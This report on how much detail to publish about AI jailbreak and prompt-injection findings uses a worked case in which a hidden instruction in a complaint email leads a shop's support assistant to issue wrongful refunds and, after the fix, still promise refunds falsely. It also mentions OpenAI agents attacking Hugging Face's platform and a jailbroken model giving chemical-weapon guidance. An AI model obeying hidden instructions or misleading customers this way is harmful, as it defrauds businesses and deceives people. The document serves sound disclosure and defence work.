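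### A test for each detail

In their October 2026 paper on the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues judge a release by whether it only documents a weakness or makes it materially easier to exploit, by reducing the effort, expertise or resources an attacker needs. They cite a literature review of how companies disclose cyber incidents to support this test, so it is based on reasoning rather than experiments.

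How much detail a report can publish depends on what attackers already have. Published research already shows that hidden instructions sometimes fool assistants that handle email. A thief who knows only that might need 22 hours and 61 emails to get a first refund, as the testers did. With the working email, they would need about 14 attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.07) and hardly any skill. Printing the email therefore makes theft much easier wherever it still works, while describing the general method only documents the weakness.

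However, an attack should count as "already public" only if the working combination of techniques is public, not just the individual techniques. FAR.AI's search used only public techniques, but according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models below an estimated $14,000. A report that printed a working combination for either model could save an attacker at least that much. It would save very little for Grok 4.5, where the estimated cost was about $58.

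Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) anticipated this test in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, which compares what a publication gives attackers with what it gives defenders. They argue that the attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. For example, a casual thief probably couldn't write a version of the RA-03 email but could easily copy one, whereas a professional fraud team could write its own. Ready-made prompts and code extend the zone to people with very little skill.

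Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common excuse for publishing, that other researchers have published something similar or soon will. They think researchers should ask what decision they want the whole field to make. That is a good answer to the claim that somebody else will publish soon, since every researcher could say the same. But it goes too far when anyone can already copy the exact prompt from a popular website, because leaving the prompt out of one more report protects nobody.

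### Six factors

The table applies the main factors to the refund email and to a much worse hypothetical case.

| Factor | The refund email | A universal jailbreak for biological weapons on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Fraud, at most 200 euros at a time | Mass death |
| Transfer to other systems | Possible at other shops, but untested | Possible on related models |
| Scale | Cheap to repeat until an employee notices | Cheap to repeat on the attacker's own computers |
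| Existence of a fix | A payment rule, already installed at this shop | None that reaches every copy |
| Whether information is what attackers lack | Yes, for thieves without the skill to find it | Largely, though they also need materials and laboratory skills |
| Whether release can be undone | No, but the fix makes the email worthless here | No |

A flaw's severity alone doesn't determine how much detail a report can publish. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, greater potential harm increases both the dangers and the benefits of disclosure. For example, a flaw that could bankrupt a shop is more dangerous to publish, but other shops also have more reason to know about it.

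Whether a fix exists usually matters more. Software companies can often write a patch within weeks, send it out automatically and remove the flaw completely. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper on locks that showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The researcher wrote that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing the method. His openness came from computer security, where the owner of a flawed product can usually repair it.

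If a fix exists but most operators haven't installed it, the exact attack is still dangerous. The shop's payment rule protects only that shop. Other shops would have to learn about the weakness and change their own payment tools, and a description of the cause and the remedy is enough for them to do that.

Attackers also sometimes lack something other than information. Someone who wants to pass a stolen password to the assistant already knows how but needs the password, so publishing more about the method would change little. More detail could help a thief who has a customer account and plenty of spare time and lacks only the right words.

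### Why open-weight models are harder

Researchers often agree to stay silent about an attack until a fix is out. The developer of a closed model can change a filter on its own servers, and every customer gets the change at once. The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version, but nobody has to install it and attackers have good reason to keep the old one, so the exact attack may never become harmless.

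An attacker can also run a private copy of an open-weight model, where no company can notice thousands of failed attempts or suspend the account. Maple and colleagues therefore consider disclosure especially risky for these models, as they do for attacks that transfer or scale easily.

Even when a model's weights are available, a published jailbreak prompt would help many people who could not remove the safeguards themselves, because retraining takes some skill and computing power and pasting a prompt takes neither. People who hold the weights may be able to train the model's refusals away, in which case the prompt would help them little.

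Much depends on where the harm happens. If the refund assistant ran on an open-weight model, the payment rule would work just as well because it is outside the model. If the harm is the text itself, such as instructions for making a weapon, an attacker running a private copy can leave out any outside filter.

### What MLCommons published and withheld

All eight systems in the MLCommons benchmark are open-weight models. The organisation's October 2026 policy divides the material as follows.

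| Material | Published | Withheld from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each named system | Overall grade and resilience gap | Results by kind of harm and by attack category |
| Results pooled across systems | By kind of harm and by attack category | – |
| Attacks | Taxonomy, broad categories, selection method | Which attacks the team used, their settings, templates and code |
| Prompts | How the team chose the original requests, and how many | The finished attack prompts, and which attack went with which request |
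| Automated judge | Stages, scoring rules and error rates | Component models, prompts, decoding procedures, thresholds and rules for combining scores |
| Underlying records | – | Prompts, responses, human labels and scores |

MLCommons lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine the withheld material under controlled conditions. So far, one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack implementations. That is better than no review, but a review by an outsider with no stake in the benchmark would be more convincing.

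Benchmarks may withhold material to prevent gaming as well as misuse. If developers knew the judge's models and prompts, they could tune their systems to score well with the judge without making them safer, and if they knew the attacks, they could train against them. An auditor who reads that a benchmark withheld material for "security" should ask whether the concern was misuse or gaming, because the material that needs protecting may differ.

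Attackers can learn something from the published results. In the pooled results for the eight systems, role-play and templates worked best, followed by requests wrapped in a structured format. Publishing this seems acceptable under the disclosure test, because earlier research had already found narrative and template-based prompts effective, and an attacker who knows only the category still has to write a working prompt.

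MLCommons treats each decision to disclose as irreversible, because nobody can recall results once they are public. It therefore judges material by the worst realistic harm, not the typical one. For each kind of harm, it considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, whether the content has any lawful purpose, whether attackers lack information or physical resources, and how sophisticated the likely attackers are. MLCommons can still publish withheld details in the next version, but a company choosing between the eight systems today can't see which of them handles requests about fraud worst.

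#### Weapons and child sexual exploitation

For weapons of mass harm, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all systems. The worst outcomes would be catastrophic and hard to contain, and a lack of specialised knowledge is what holds attackers back. Publishing separate results for each system could also show attackers which model to try first.

Child sexual exploitation received equal scrutiny because it is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose. Child-safety experts advised MLCommons that results for each system would help organisations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons plans to publish them in future versions. Offenders could use the same results to choose a model, so the plan makes sense only if those organisations gain more from it than offenders do, which the experts are better placed to judge than benchmark designers.

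#### Why accuracy delayed the detailed results

MLCommons also accepted a member's condition that it publish a system's results by kind of harm only with margins of error, because results this sensitive must be accurate. The current version can't provide adequate margins.

Each kind of harm has only 24 original requests. If a system answered two of them unsafely without a jailbreak, the rate would be 8.3%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 26%. A second system with four unsafe answers would have twice that rate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

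That interval also assumes the judge is always right, and MLCommons considers its judge's error rates too high. The judge returns only "violating" or "not violating", with no measure of confidence, so a published margin would account only for sampling error and look more precise than it was. MLCommons has therefore held back these results for every kind of harm, including defamation and copyright, where the worst outcomes are far less severe. A wrong figure for those two might unfairly damage a developer or mislead a buyer.

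By contrast, MLCommons has become more open about which systems it tested. It removed the systems' identities from its version 0.5 report, but named all eight systems in version 1.0 after giving the developers 14 days' notice. Developers could decline publication only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

### The case for openness

Many security researchers would find this policy too secretive. The older tradition of "full disclosure" holds that researchers should publish all the details of a flaw. The security writer Bruce Schneier defends this tradition in an essay whose title calls it a "damned good idea". Before full disclosure became normal, he writes, software companies ignored flaws that researchers reported privately and called flaws "theoretical" when researchers announced them without details. Companies began to make repairs only when researchers published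 everything.

His explanation is that a flaw mostly harms users, so the company has little reason to pay for a repair until bad publicity makes the flaw expensive for the company. On this view, giving the company a head start before publication works only because the researcher can still threaten to publish.

Schneier (2008), in *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome*, argues that suppressing the details of a flaw relies on three false assumptions: that criminals don't do their own research, that nobody else will find the flaw, and that the information won't leak. He adds that customers who never see the details can't judge what they are buying.

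*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach to AI, publishing its attack prompts with the models' responses, the judge's verdicts and the attack settings. Chao and colleagues complain that nobody could reproduce the results of many earlier studies because they withheld their prompts, used private code or relied on commercial models that kept changing.

They defend the release on the grounds that the code for most attacks was already public, that most of the harmful information the prompts were meant to elicit was available through search engines, and that developers could train models to resist the published prompts. They also showed the prompts and results to leading AI companies before publication. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the argument about training but acknowledges that researchers have hesitated to share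 such prompts for fear of misuse.

The second ground has weakened the most. It may have been true of the 100 harmful behaviours in a 2024 benchmark, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) warn in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that jailbroken models may already be able to help with chemical or biological weapons. If so, search engines are no longer an adequate substitute for the models, and a working prompt gives access to more dangerous help than it used to.

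### Which claims have evidence

MLCommons couldn't reproduce the published success rates of some attacks it implemented, which gives some support to the complaint about replication. Maple and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to different definitions of success and different models, so access to the original prompts would have solved only part of the problem.

The evidence that publication forces companies to act is mostly historical. Schneier tells a plausible story about software companies but offers no measurements. There are similar stories about AI companies. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had gotten its model to give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also report that Anthropic opened a more transparent reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks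 after the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5. That pressure came from a government, which suggests that publishing working prompts isn't the only way to get companies to act.

Two studies of ordinary software flaws contradict the strongest claim against secrecy, that attackers will find everything anyway and so publication makes no difference to them. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares full disclosure of flaws with limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the potential targets, and raised the risk of a first attack.

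The other study, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, used security alerts from 960 clients of a US security company. Immediate disclosure again sped up the spread of attacks and slightly increased the share of targets they reached. But the total volume of attacks fell slightly, which complicates the case for secrecy. Neither study covers jailbreaks, and an AI developer may need longer than a software company to fix a flaw.

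There is less direct evidence on the misuse of published jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the armed group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help with weapons and attack planning. This training is good evidence that dangerous people want working jailbreak prompts, but it doesn't show that they got any from research papers.

Chao and colleagues tested the most popular jailbreak template from a public website, and the result supports both sides of the debate. The template worked on 90% of the behaviours with Vicuna and on none with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They think OpenAI had probably blocked it because it was so popular, which would mean that publicity led to a fix. GPT-4 would have had a perfect score on a benchmark containing only that template, but a newer attack succeeded on 78% of the behaviours.

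Chao and colleagues guard against a related problem by barring people who submit attacks or defences from using the benchmark's judge in their methods, and by reserving the right to check suspicious successes by hand. These rules are hard to enforce once the judge is public, and they don't stop developers from training on the prompts.

The evidence doesn't justify one rule for every report. Publishing prompts openly is reasonable for old models, mild harms and techniques that are already easy to copy. For a working attack on a current system, controlled access allows less scrutiny but still lets qualified people repeat the test. Shevlane and Dafoe also suspected that openness would improve security less often in AI than in ordinary software, because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

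### Choosing a level of detail

A report can disclose that a flaw exists, name the type of attack, explain why it worked, show a sanitised example, print the exact prompt, or supply a program that generates similar prompts. The first three give defenders most of what they need. Printing the exact prompt usually saves an attacker the most work, and supplying a program lets them attack at a larger scale.

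*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, discloses that requests framed as academic work, simulations or operational tasks succeeded. It includes this detail because earlier research had already described those approaches. It withholds the exact prompts and the descriptions of two test objectives, but researchers can ask the author for the full material. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose similar limits for confidentiality agreements, which would cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay.

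*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) describes a more formal arrangement with two sets of files. The public set contains the test procedure, sanitised prompts, scoring rules, summary figures and notes on what is missing. The restricted set contains full transcripts and shows which provider's model produced each one.

A cryptographic commitment lets reviewers check that nobody has altered the restricted files. The researchers run an archive of the files through a hash function and share the result, a short string of characters called a fingerprint. A reviewer who later receives the archive repeats the calculation. If anybody has changed even one character, the fingerprints won't match. If the file is very short, the researchers should add random text first, or an outsider could guess the contents and test each guess against the fingerprint. A matching fingerprint proves only that the files haven't changed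 since it was created, so the researchers could still have left out an embarrassing test beforehand.

### The refund finding, rewritten for the public

The shop has fixed RA-03 and wants to publish it. The table goes through the fields of the original record.

| Field | Decision | Public entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Keep | RA-03 | Lets an auditor match the public and full versions |
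| Affected component | Generalise | A support assistant built on a commercial language model, with a payment tool | Similar shops can recognise themselves; the exact release would point thieves to other users of it |
| Preconditions | Generalise | A customer account and a paid order small enough for an automatic refund | The 200-euro limit would tell thieves how much to ask for |
| What the attacker gains | Generalise | A wrongful refund of a low three-figure sum, while keeping the goods | Shows the scale of the loss but not the limit |
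| Evidence | Remove, and say so | Records in a restricted annex, with a fingerprint | The annex contains the working email |
| Repeat rate | Keep | 14 wrongful refunds in 200 trials; none in 100 without the hidden instruction | Shows that the attack was real, and saves a thief no searching |
| Severity | Keep | 5.3 on CVSS and 7.1 on OWASP's scale, with the settings | Readers can check the rating |
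| Likely cause | Keep | The assistant obeyed text in an email, and the payment tool acted on its request alone | Published research already covers this weakness, and other shops need to look for it |
| Fix | Keep | Automatic refunds only after the warehouse records a return | Other shops can copy it, and customers will read the rule in the returns policy anyway |
| Owner | Generalise | The payments team, with a deadline of 26 June 2026 | An engineer's name is useful mainly to someone who wants to deceive the staff |
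| Status | Keep | Fixed, retest passed | Tells readers that the old email no longer works here |
| Retest | Keep, and add the false promises | No refunds in 200 trials on 29 and 30 June 2026; 27 replies still promised one | Otherwise readers might think the assistant now resists the attack |

The shop also has to check the cuts against one another. The 200-euro figure appears again in the full record's reasons for the severity score, so the shop must generalise it there too in the public version. Less obviously, stating that a thief needs six refunds to reach 1,000 euros would reveal the approximate amount, because if five refunds aren't enough and six are, each one must be worth between 167 and 200 euros.

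The finished entry could open like this:

> In June 2026, testers with an ordinary customer account hid an instruction in a complaint email. In 14 of 200 trials, the support assistant issued a refund that the shop did not owe. It issued none in 100 trials without the instruction. The payment tool had acted on the assistant's request alone. The tool now pays automatically only after the warehouse records a return. The same email then produced no refunds in 200 trials, although 27 replies still promised one. We have withheld the email and the limit for automatic refunds because they could help someone defraud this shop or others.

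The last sentence states what was left out and why, much as California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers. The paragraph gives another shop enough detail to check whether its own payment tool acts on the assistant's claims without verifying them, but a thief would still have to find an email that works.

A cautious lawyer might shorten the entry to "Testers found a medium-severity issue in the support assistant, and the shop has resolved it." This removes facts that readers need and that would have given the thief almost no help. Readers can't tell whether the issue involved money, private data or something minor, or whether an attacker needed a customer account or a stolen staff password. They can't judge the retest because they don't know how often the attack worked, and another shop wouldn't know what to look for. Calling the issue "resolved" also hides the 27 false promises.

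In *Faux Disclosure*, Schneier (2006) recommends an essay about a similar problem, in which researchers disclose a flaw "without really disclosing it". Two researchers had shown a video at a security conference of themselves taking over an Apple laptop in less than a minute. The demonstration made headlines, but a video doesn't let anyone else repeat the test. The shop's one-sentence version is worse because it also leaves out what the attack achieved.

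The testers can try out the public entry before the shop releases it. They could give it to a colleague who has the same skills but has never seen the email, and ask them to get a wrongful refund from a test copy with the payment rule switched off. If this also takes about 22 hours, the entry probably didn't help. If it takes 40 minutes, the testers should find out which sentence revealed the method, although a single colleague could also just have been lucky.

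## Who receives which version of the report, and when?

Another shop can use the public entry on RA-03 to check its own payment tool, but the payments engineer couldn't repeat the attack from that entry. The people who need the working email also need it weeks before the public reads anything.

### Three versions of one report

Brundage and colleagues propose three versions of an audit report. The board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report. Other employees and government bodies could receive a lightly redacted one. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

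This sorts readers mostly by seniority, which works less well for attack evidence. A director has to know that RA-03 existed and what it could have cost, but has no use for the exact wording of the email. The payments engineer is far more junior and can't do the repair without it. The shop could divide its report as follows:

| Material | Recipients | When |
|---|---|---|
| The working email and all trial records | Payments engineer, testers who do the retest, auditor | The day the testers confirm the finding |
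| Every finding, with severity, owner and status | Directors; a regulator with the power to ask | End of testing, updated after the retest |
| The same report without the refund limit and staff names | Customer service and other staff | After the fix |
| Summary with the auditor's statement | Customers, other shops | An agreed publication date |

The auditor's statement is useful only if "fair" means more than "accurate". Suppose the full report has nine findings, and the shop's summary correctly describes only the four it has fixed. Every sentence is true, but a customer would think the assistant is more secure than it is. A sensible test is whether someone who reads only the summary would reach the same overall conclusion as someone who reads the full report. The statement should also identify the exact text it covers, or the shop could edit the summary later and keep the auditor's name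 on it.

Accountants already issue restricted and public versions of similar reports. The restricted version, a SOC 2 report, follows standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and examines how a service company protects its customers' data and systems. A SOC 3 report covers similar material for the general public.

| | SOC 2 (Type 2, which covers a period of time) | SOC 3 |
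|---|---|---|
| Readers | Customers, business partners and regulators who know enough to interpret it, usually under a confidentiality agreement | Anyone |
| Auditor's opinion | Yes | Yes |
| Description of the system | Detailed | Short |
| Each test and its result | Yes | No |

A public summary of an attack simulation should contain more than a SOC 3 report does. Readers of a SOC 3 report can look up the criteria behind the opinion, because many companies use the same ones. A claim like "The assistant resisted our attacks" has no standard meaning, so the summary has to keep the number of attempts, what kind of attacker was simulated, and which findings remain open. The shop also shouldn't treat the model developer's SOC 2 report as a substitute for its prompt-injection results. A SOC 2 report normally covers things like who can log in to the developer's servers, not how the model handles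 a hostile email.

### A confidential annex for regulators

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, April 2026) covers models that developers use inside the company, often for weeks before release. It recommends that developers describe their defences against dishonest employees in a separate confidential annex, because details of access rules, monitoring and staff vetting could help such an employee. Regulators would then receive the sensitive material without developers redacting the rest of the report. Evidence about models that misbehave on their own would stay in the main report, which is more suitable for a public summary.

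They propose the annex only for insider threats, but it would also suit attack evidence. The shop could put the email, the transcripts and the refund limit in the annex and leave the main text intact. Readers would then know where the missing material is, which would be much harder to tell in a report with forty blacked-out passages.

Delaney and colleagues would let companies redact public summaries to protect intellectual property or public safety. They add that a misbehaving AI system might also read the published text and learn how the company monitors it. They are stricter about regulators, saying that a company shouldn't withhold material safety information on grounds of confidentiality alone if the regulator has the legal authority to see it. They also say that a company that leaves out a kind of evidence should explain why that evidence would be uninformative.

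A developer that promises to share the full version of a report has to specify which report it means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a framework in which the developer says it may give vetted red teams or government agencies "unredacted versions". That phrase could refer to reports on whether the company follows its own framework, benchmark results or even a staff survey. The framework scored 10% on the involvement of external auditors.

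### Checking a report with parts removed

Someone who has only the public version can't tell whether the firm removed a dangerous detail or an embarrassing one. Five practices make this easier to check.

The report should mark every cut and give the reason. A useful note would read, "The testers removed the hidden instruction in the email because it could help a thief. The conclusion does not depend on it." Readers learn almost nothing from a blank space or the word "confidential". The note should also state who asked for the cut, because a cut that the testers made to prevent fraud deserves more trust than one the client requested.

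The testers also need to keep what they removed from the report. If they delete the transcripts after publication, nobody can later check whether the cuts were justified. The contract should therefore set a retention period and name who holds the files, ideally including someone other than the testers.

The testers can make the files they keep more convincing by registering a digital fingerprint of their draft and records with an outside timestamping service before the shop sees the draft. If the shop then persuades them to delete a finding, a reviewer can compare the published report with the earlier draft.

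A second auditor can then read the full version and check the redactions. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. The second auditor doesn't always have to check every redaction. Suppose a report has 40 redactions, four of which hide unfavourable results. An auditor who checks ten at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four. Checking 20 raises the chance to about 95%.

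When the company and the auditor disagree about redactions, Brundage and colleagues would send the dispute to arbitration or, once one exists, to a body that sets standards for auditors. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion piece in the Financial Express, proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold from the public version. The report would still record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for the cuts and whether there was any material disagreement. This seems the better arrangement for attack details, because a general arbitrator may not know whether a sentence would help an attacker. The two sides should choose the reviewer before testing starts, when neither knows which findings it will want to protect.

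None of this reveals what the evaluator never saw. In November 2026, OpenAI announced assessments by four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Under such terms, even a report published in full could leave readers with incomplete information. Evaluators should therefore list refused requests as well as redactions in their reports.

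### What AEF-1 lets evaluators publish

The evaluators' standard, AEF-1, is titled "Minimum operating conditions for independent third party AI evaluations". *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the forum behind it, including METR, RAND and SecureBio, and reports that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions. Because evaluators wrote the standard, a developer has to follow it only if it agrees to do so.

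SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped draft AEF-1 and has published an account of how it meets the standard. On publication and redaction, its practice is as follows:

- SecureBio controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports.
- The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information for removal.
- SecureBio withholds hazardous biological information, using an existing list of dangerous topics or advice from academics, civil society and governments.
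- The developer has no authority to remove results in order to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings.
- If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the cuts materially affect its conclusions.

Where disclosure is appropriate, it also goes beyond the standard by publishing its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It issues corrections if it finds errors or changes its opinion.

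The fourth rule is the hardest to apply because the same fact can be both a trade secret and bad news for the developer. For example, the number of messages a developer's monitoring system can check per hour is commercially sensitive, and it may also show that the system misses most attacks. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October 2026 Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, cites a person with knowledge of past dealings who says this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

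The same report describes negotiations over who controls publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval of full texts, but that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

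Control over a report's wording matters even when no facts are removed. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI also removed non-public data. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same, but readers would need the earlier draft to judge the change in emphasis.

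### What withholding can cost

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot in July and August 2026 in which OpenAI received a 61-page report from METR and Redwood Research, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions.

Sometimes the public gets no report. In October 2024, red teamers spent two days attacking several AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in an exercise linked to a NIST testing programme. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that they found 139 new ways past the systems' safeguards, and that the finished report was never published. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED, the article's source, that officials withheld the report to avoid conflict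 with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so this explanation remains unconfirmed. A former NIST employee said releasing similar studies had been very difficult under President Biden too.

The organisers later published a short account, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). It confirms that the exercise took place and that four organisations submitted models or applications for testing. It calls the government partner "undisclosed" and gives no count of successful attacks, so readers can't use it to check the figure of 139.

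Fear of misuse can't explain why the whole report went unpublished. The exercise also tested NIST's list of generative AI risks, and participants reportedly found some of its categories too vague to use. Publishing that finding would have helped other testers without teaching attackers anything. Representatives of the companies attended, so the companies probably learned about at least some weaknesses in their own products, but their customers did not.

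A contract can reduce this risk by setting a publication date and stating what happens if the client misses it. Thirty days after a missed date, the shop's testers might have the right to publish the scope, the number of findings at each severity and the number still open, but no attack details. A client could still refuse such a term, and an auditor would want to know if it did.

### From private notice to publication

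A company that wants to publish may still have to wait for others. The payment rule protects the shop, but the underlying model still follows instructions in customers' emails, and other businesses use the same model. So the shop and its testers need to tell the model's developer before they publish. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure.

| Step | What happens in the refund case | Date in 2026 |
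|---|---|---|
| Private notice | The testers tell the developer about the flaw and propose a publication date | 22 June |
| Confirmation | The developer acknowledges the message, then reproduces the attack | 24 June and 3 July |
| Fix | The developer releases a retrained model | 17 August |
| Retest | The testers send the old email to the new model, with the shop's payment rule switched off in a test copy | 20 August |
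| Publication | The shop releases its entry, and the developer informs other customers | 21 September |

In their first message, the testers should say that they have found a flaw and ask for a secure way to send the details. They shouldn't include the email itself, since many employees may read a general support inbox, and so may an AI assistant that obeys hidden instructions. Many companies publish a security contact on their website, often in a standard file called security.txt. If nobody answers, the testers can ask a coordination centre for help. An automated reply like the one xAI sent Barton-Cooper doesn't count as confirmation.

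The developer then needs enough information to repeat the attack, including the model version, the settings and the success rate, which is easy to forget. If the attack works 7% of the time, a developer who sends the email 20 times has about a 23% chance of seeing no refund, and might close the case as a false alarm. With 60 attempts, that chance falls to about 1%, so the testers should tell the developer how many times to try.

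Suppose the new model issues two refunds in 200 trials. The fix has helped, since a thief who sends ten emails would now have about a 10% chance of getting at least one refund, down from 52%. But the flaw remains, so the shop should keep its payment rule and the developer shouldn't tell customers that it has solved the problem. The published entry should include the dates of all five steps, so readers can see how long the developer had and how long each step took.

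A deadline stops a slow company from postponing publication forever. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has long given companies 90 days to repair a flaw. If the company meets the deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the repair. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has traditionally allowed 45 days. Retraining a model may take longer than patching software, but adding a limit to a payment tool may take only an afternoon. The shop's plan allows 91 days. If thieves start using the email in July, the shop should warn others at once, even if the developer hasn't finished the repair.

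Legal deadlines for reporting incidents are separate and usually much shorter. Delaney and colleagues note that California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people could soon be killed or badly hurt. Signatories of the EU code have two to 15 days, depending on severity. Both sets of deadlines concern reports to authorities about serious incidents, so a wrongful 180-euro refund in a test wouldn't trigger either.

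### Flaws that several companies share

Suppose the testers also try the email on two other developers' models and it works on one of them. If the first developer finishes its fix in August and announces it, thieves may try the same trick on the second developer's customers. Both developers should work towards one publication date. The slower one will want more time, and a neutral coordinator is better placed to decide how much it gets than the testers, who may have one of the developers as a client.

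Businesses that build on a flawed model may need the notice too. They need to know about RA-03 early because they control the payment tools. But the tester usually has no list of these businesses, so the developer has to pass the warning on.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., March 2025) proposes a system for sharing reports of AI flaws. As *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* describes it, testers would send flaw reports on a standard form to a coordination centre, which would forward each report to subscribers who follow its tags. Meta might subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to those tagged as affecting cybersecurity. The proposal also includes rules of engagement for testers and legal protection for those who act in good faith.

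With a shared form, the shop's testers wouldn't have to describe RA-03 differently to each developer, and the centre could notice when two reports concern the same flaw. The tags need more care because the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the report before publication, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five recipients and about 55% with 40. The centre could send all subscribers a short notice that names the type of flaw and the remedy, and give the working email only to those who show that they run or repair an affected system.

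Some weaknesses will never be completely fixed. Retraining may only make an attack succeed less often, as in the refund case, and nobody can update every copy of an open-weight model. The other shops would never learn about such a weakness if publication had to wait for a full fix, so the publication date should depend on when they can protect themselves by other means, such as a rule in the payment tool. The public entry can then describe the weakness and the defence, give the attack's remaining success rate and call the flaw "partly mitigated". The testers would keep the email restricted and set a date to review that decision.

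### Protection for testers who report flaws

Brundage and colleagues point out that AI companies' terms of service, which exist to deter misuse, can also make outside researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action if they test a model or publish the results. Professional auditors worry that a company might sue them if its share price falls after a critical report, and most auditors have far less money than the developers they examine. They might sensibly decline to audit the riskiest systems, where an independent check is most useful.

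Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend "safe harbors", rules that protect people who test in good faith from lawsuits and account suspensions. The protection should apply only to people who follow disclosed rules of engagement, report flaws responsibly, don't take or misuse sensitive information and don't otherwise break the law. If a dispute arises, someone can decide afterwards whether the tester met these conditions. Brundage and colleagues also warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when a system the auditor examined causes harm.

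Even without legislation, developers can publish explicit permission to test, name a channel that accepts reports about many kinds of harm, and promise not to retaliate. RBC-Ukraine reports that more than 200 academics and researchers have signed an open letter to ask for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for auditors from company sanctions. A voluntary promise is quicker than a law but weaker, because the company can usually withdraw it and it doesn't bind anyone else.

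The shop's testers could easily overlook that last limit. The shop gave them permission to attack its assistant, but their emails also reached the developer's model through the shop's account. If the developer's systems had flagged the 400 hostile emails as real abuse, the developer could have suspended the account and left the shop without an assistant. The testers should have got the developer's written permission before 8 June, or confirmed that its published policy covered the test.

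A customer who discovers the refund flaw by chance has no contract. Under the conditions that Brundage and colleagues propose, the customer could reasonably expect protection if they sent one test email, reported the result privately and returned the 180 euros. Someone who collected six refunds, kept the money and then reported the flaw would have no good claim to protection.
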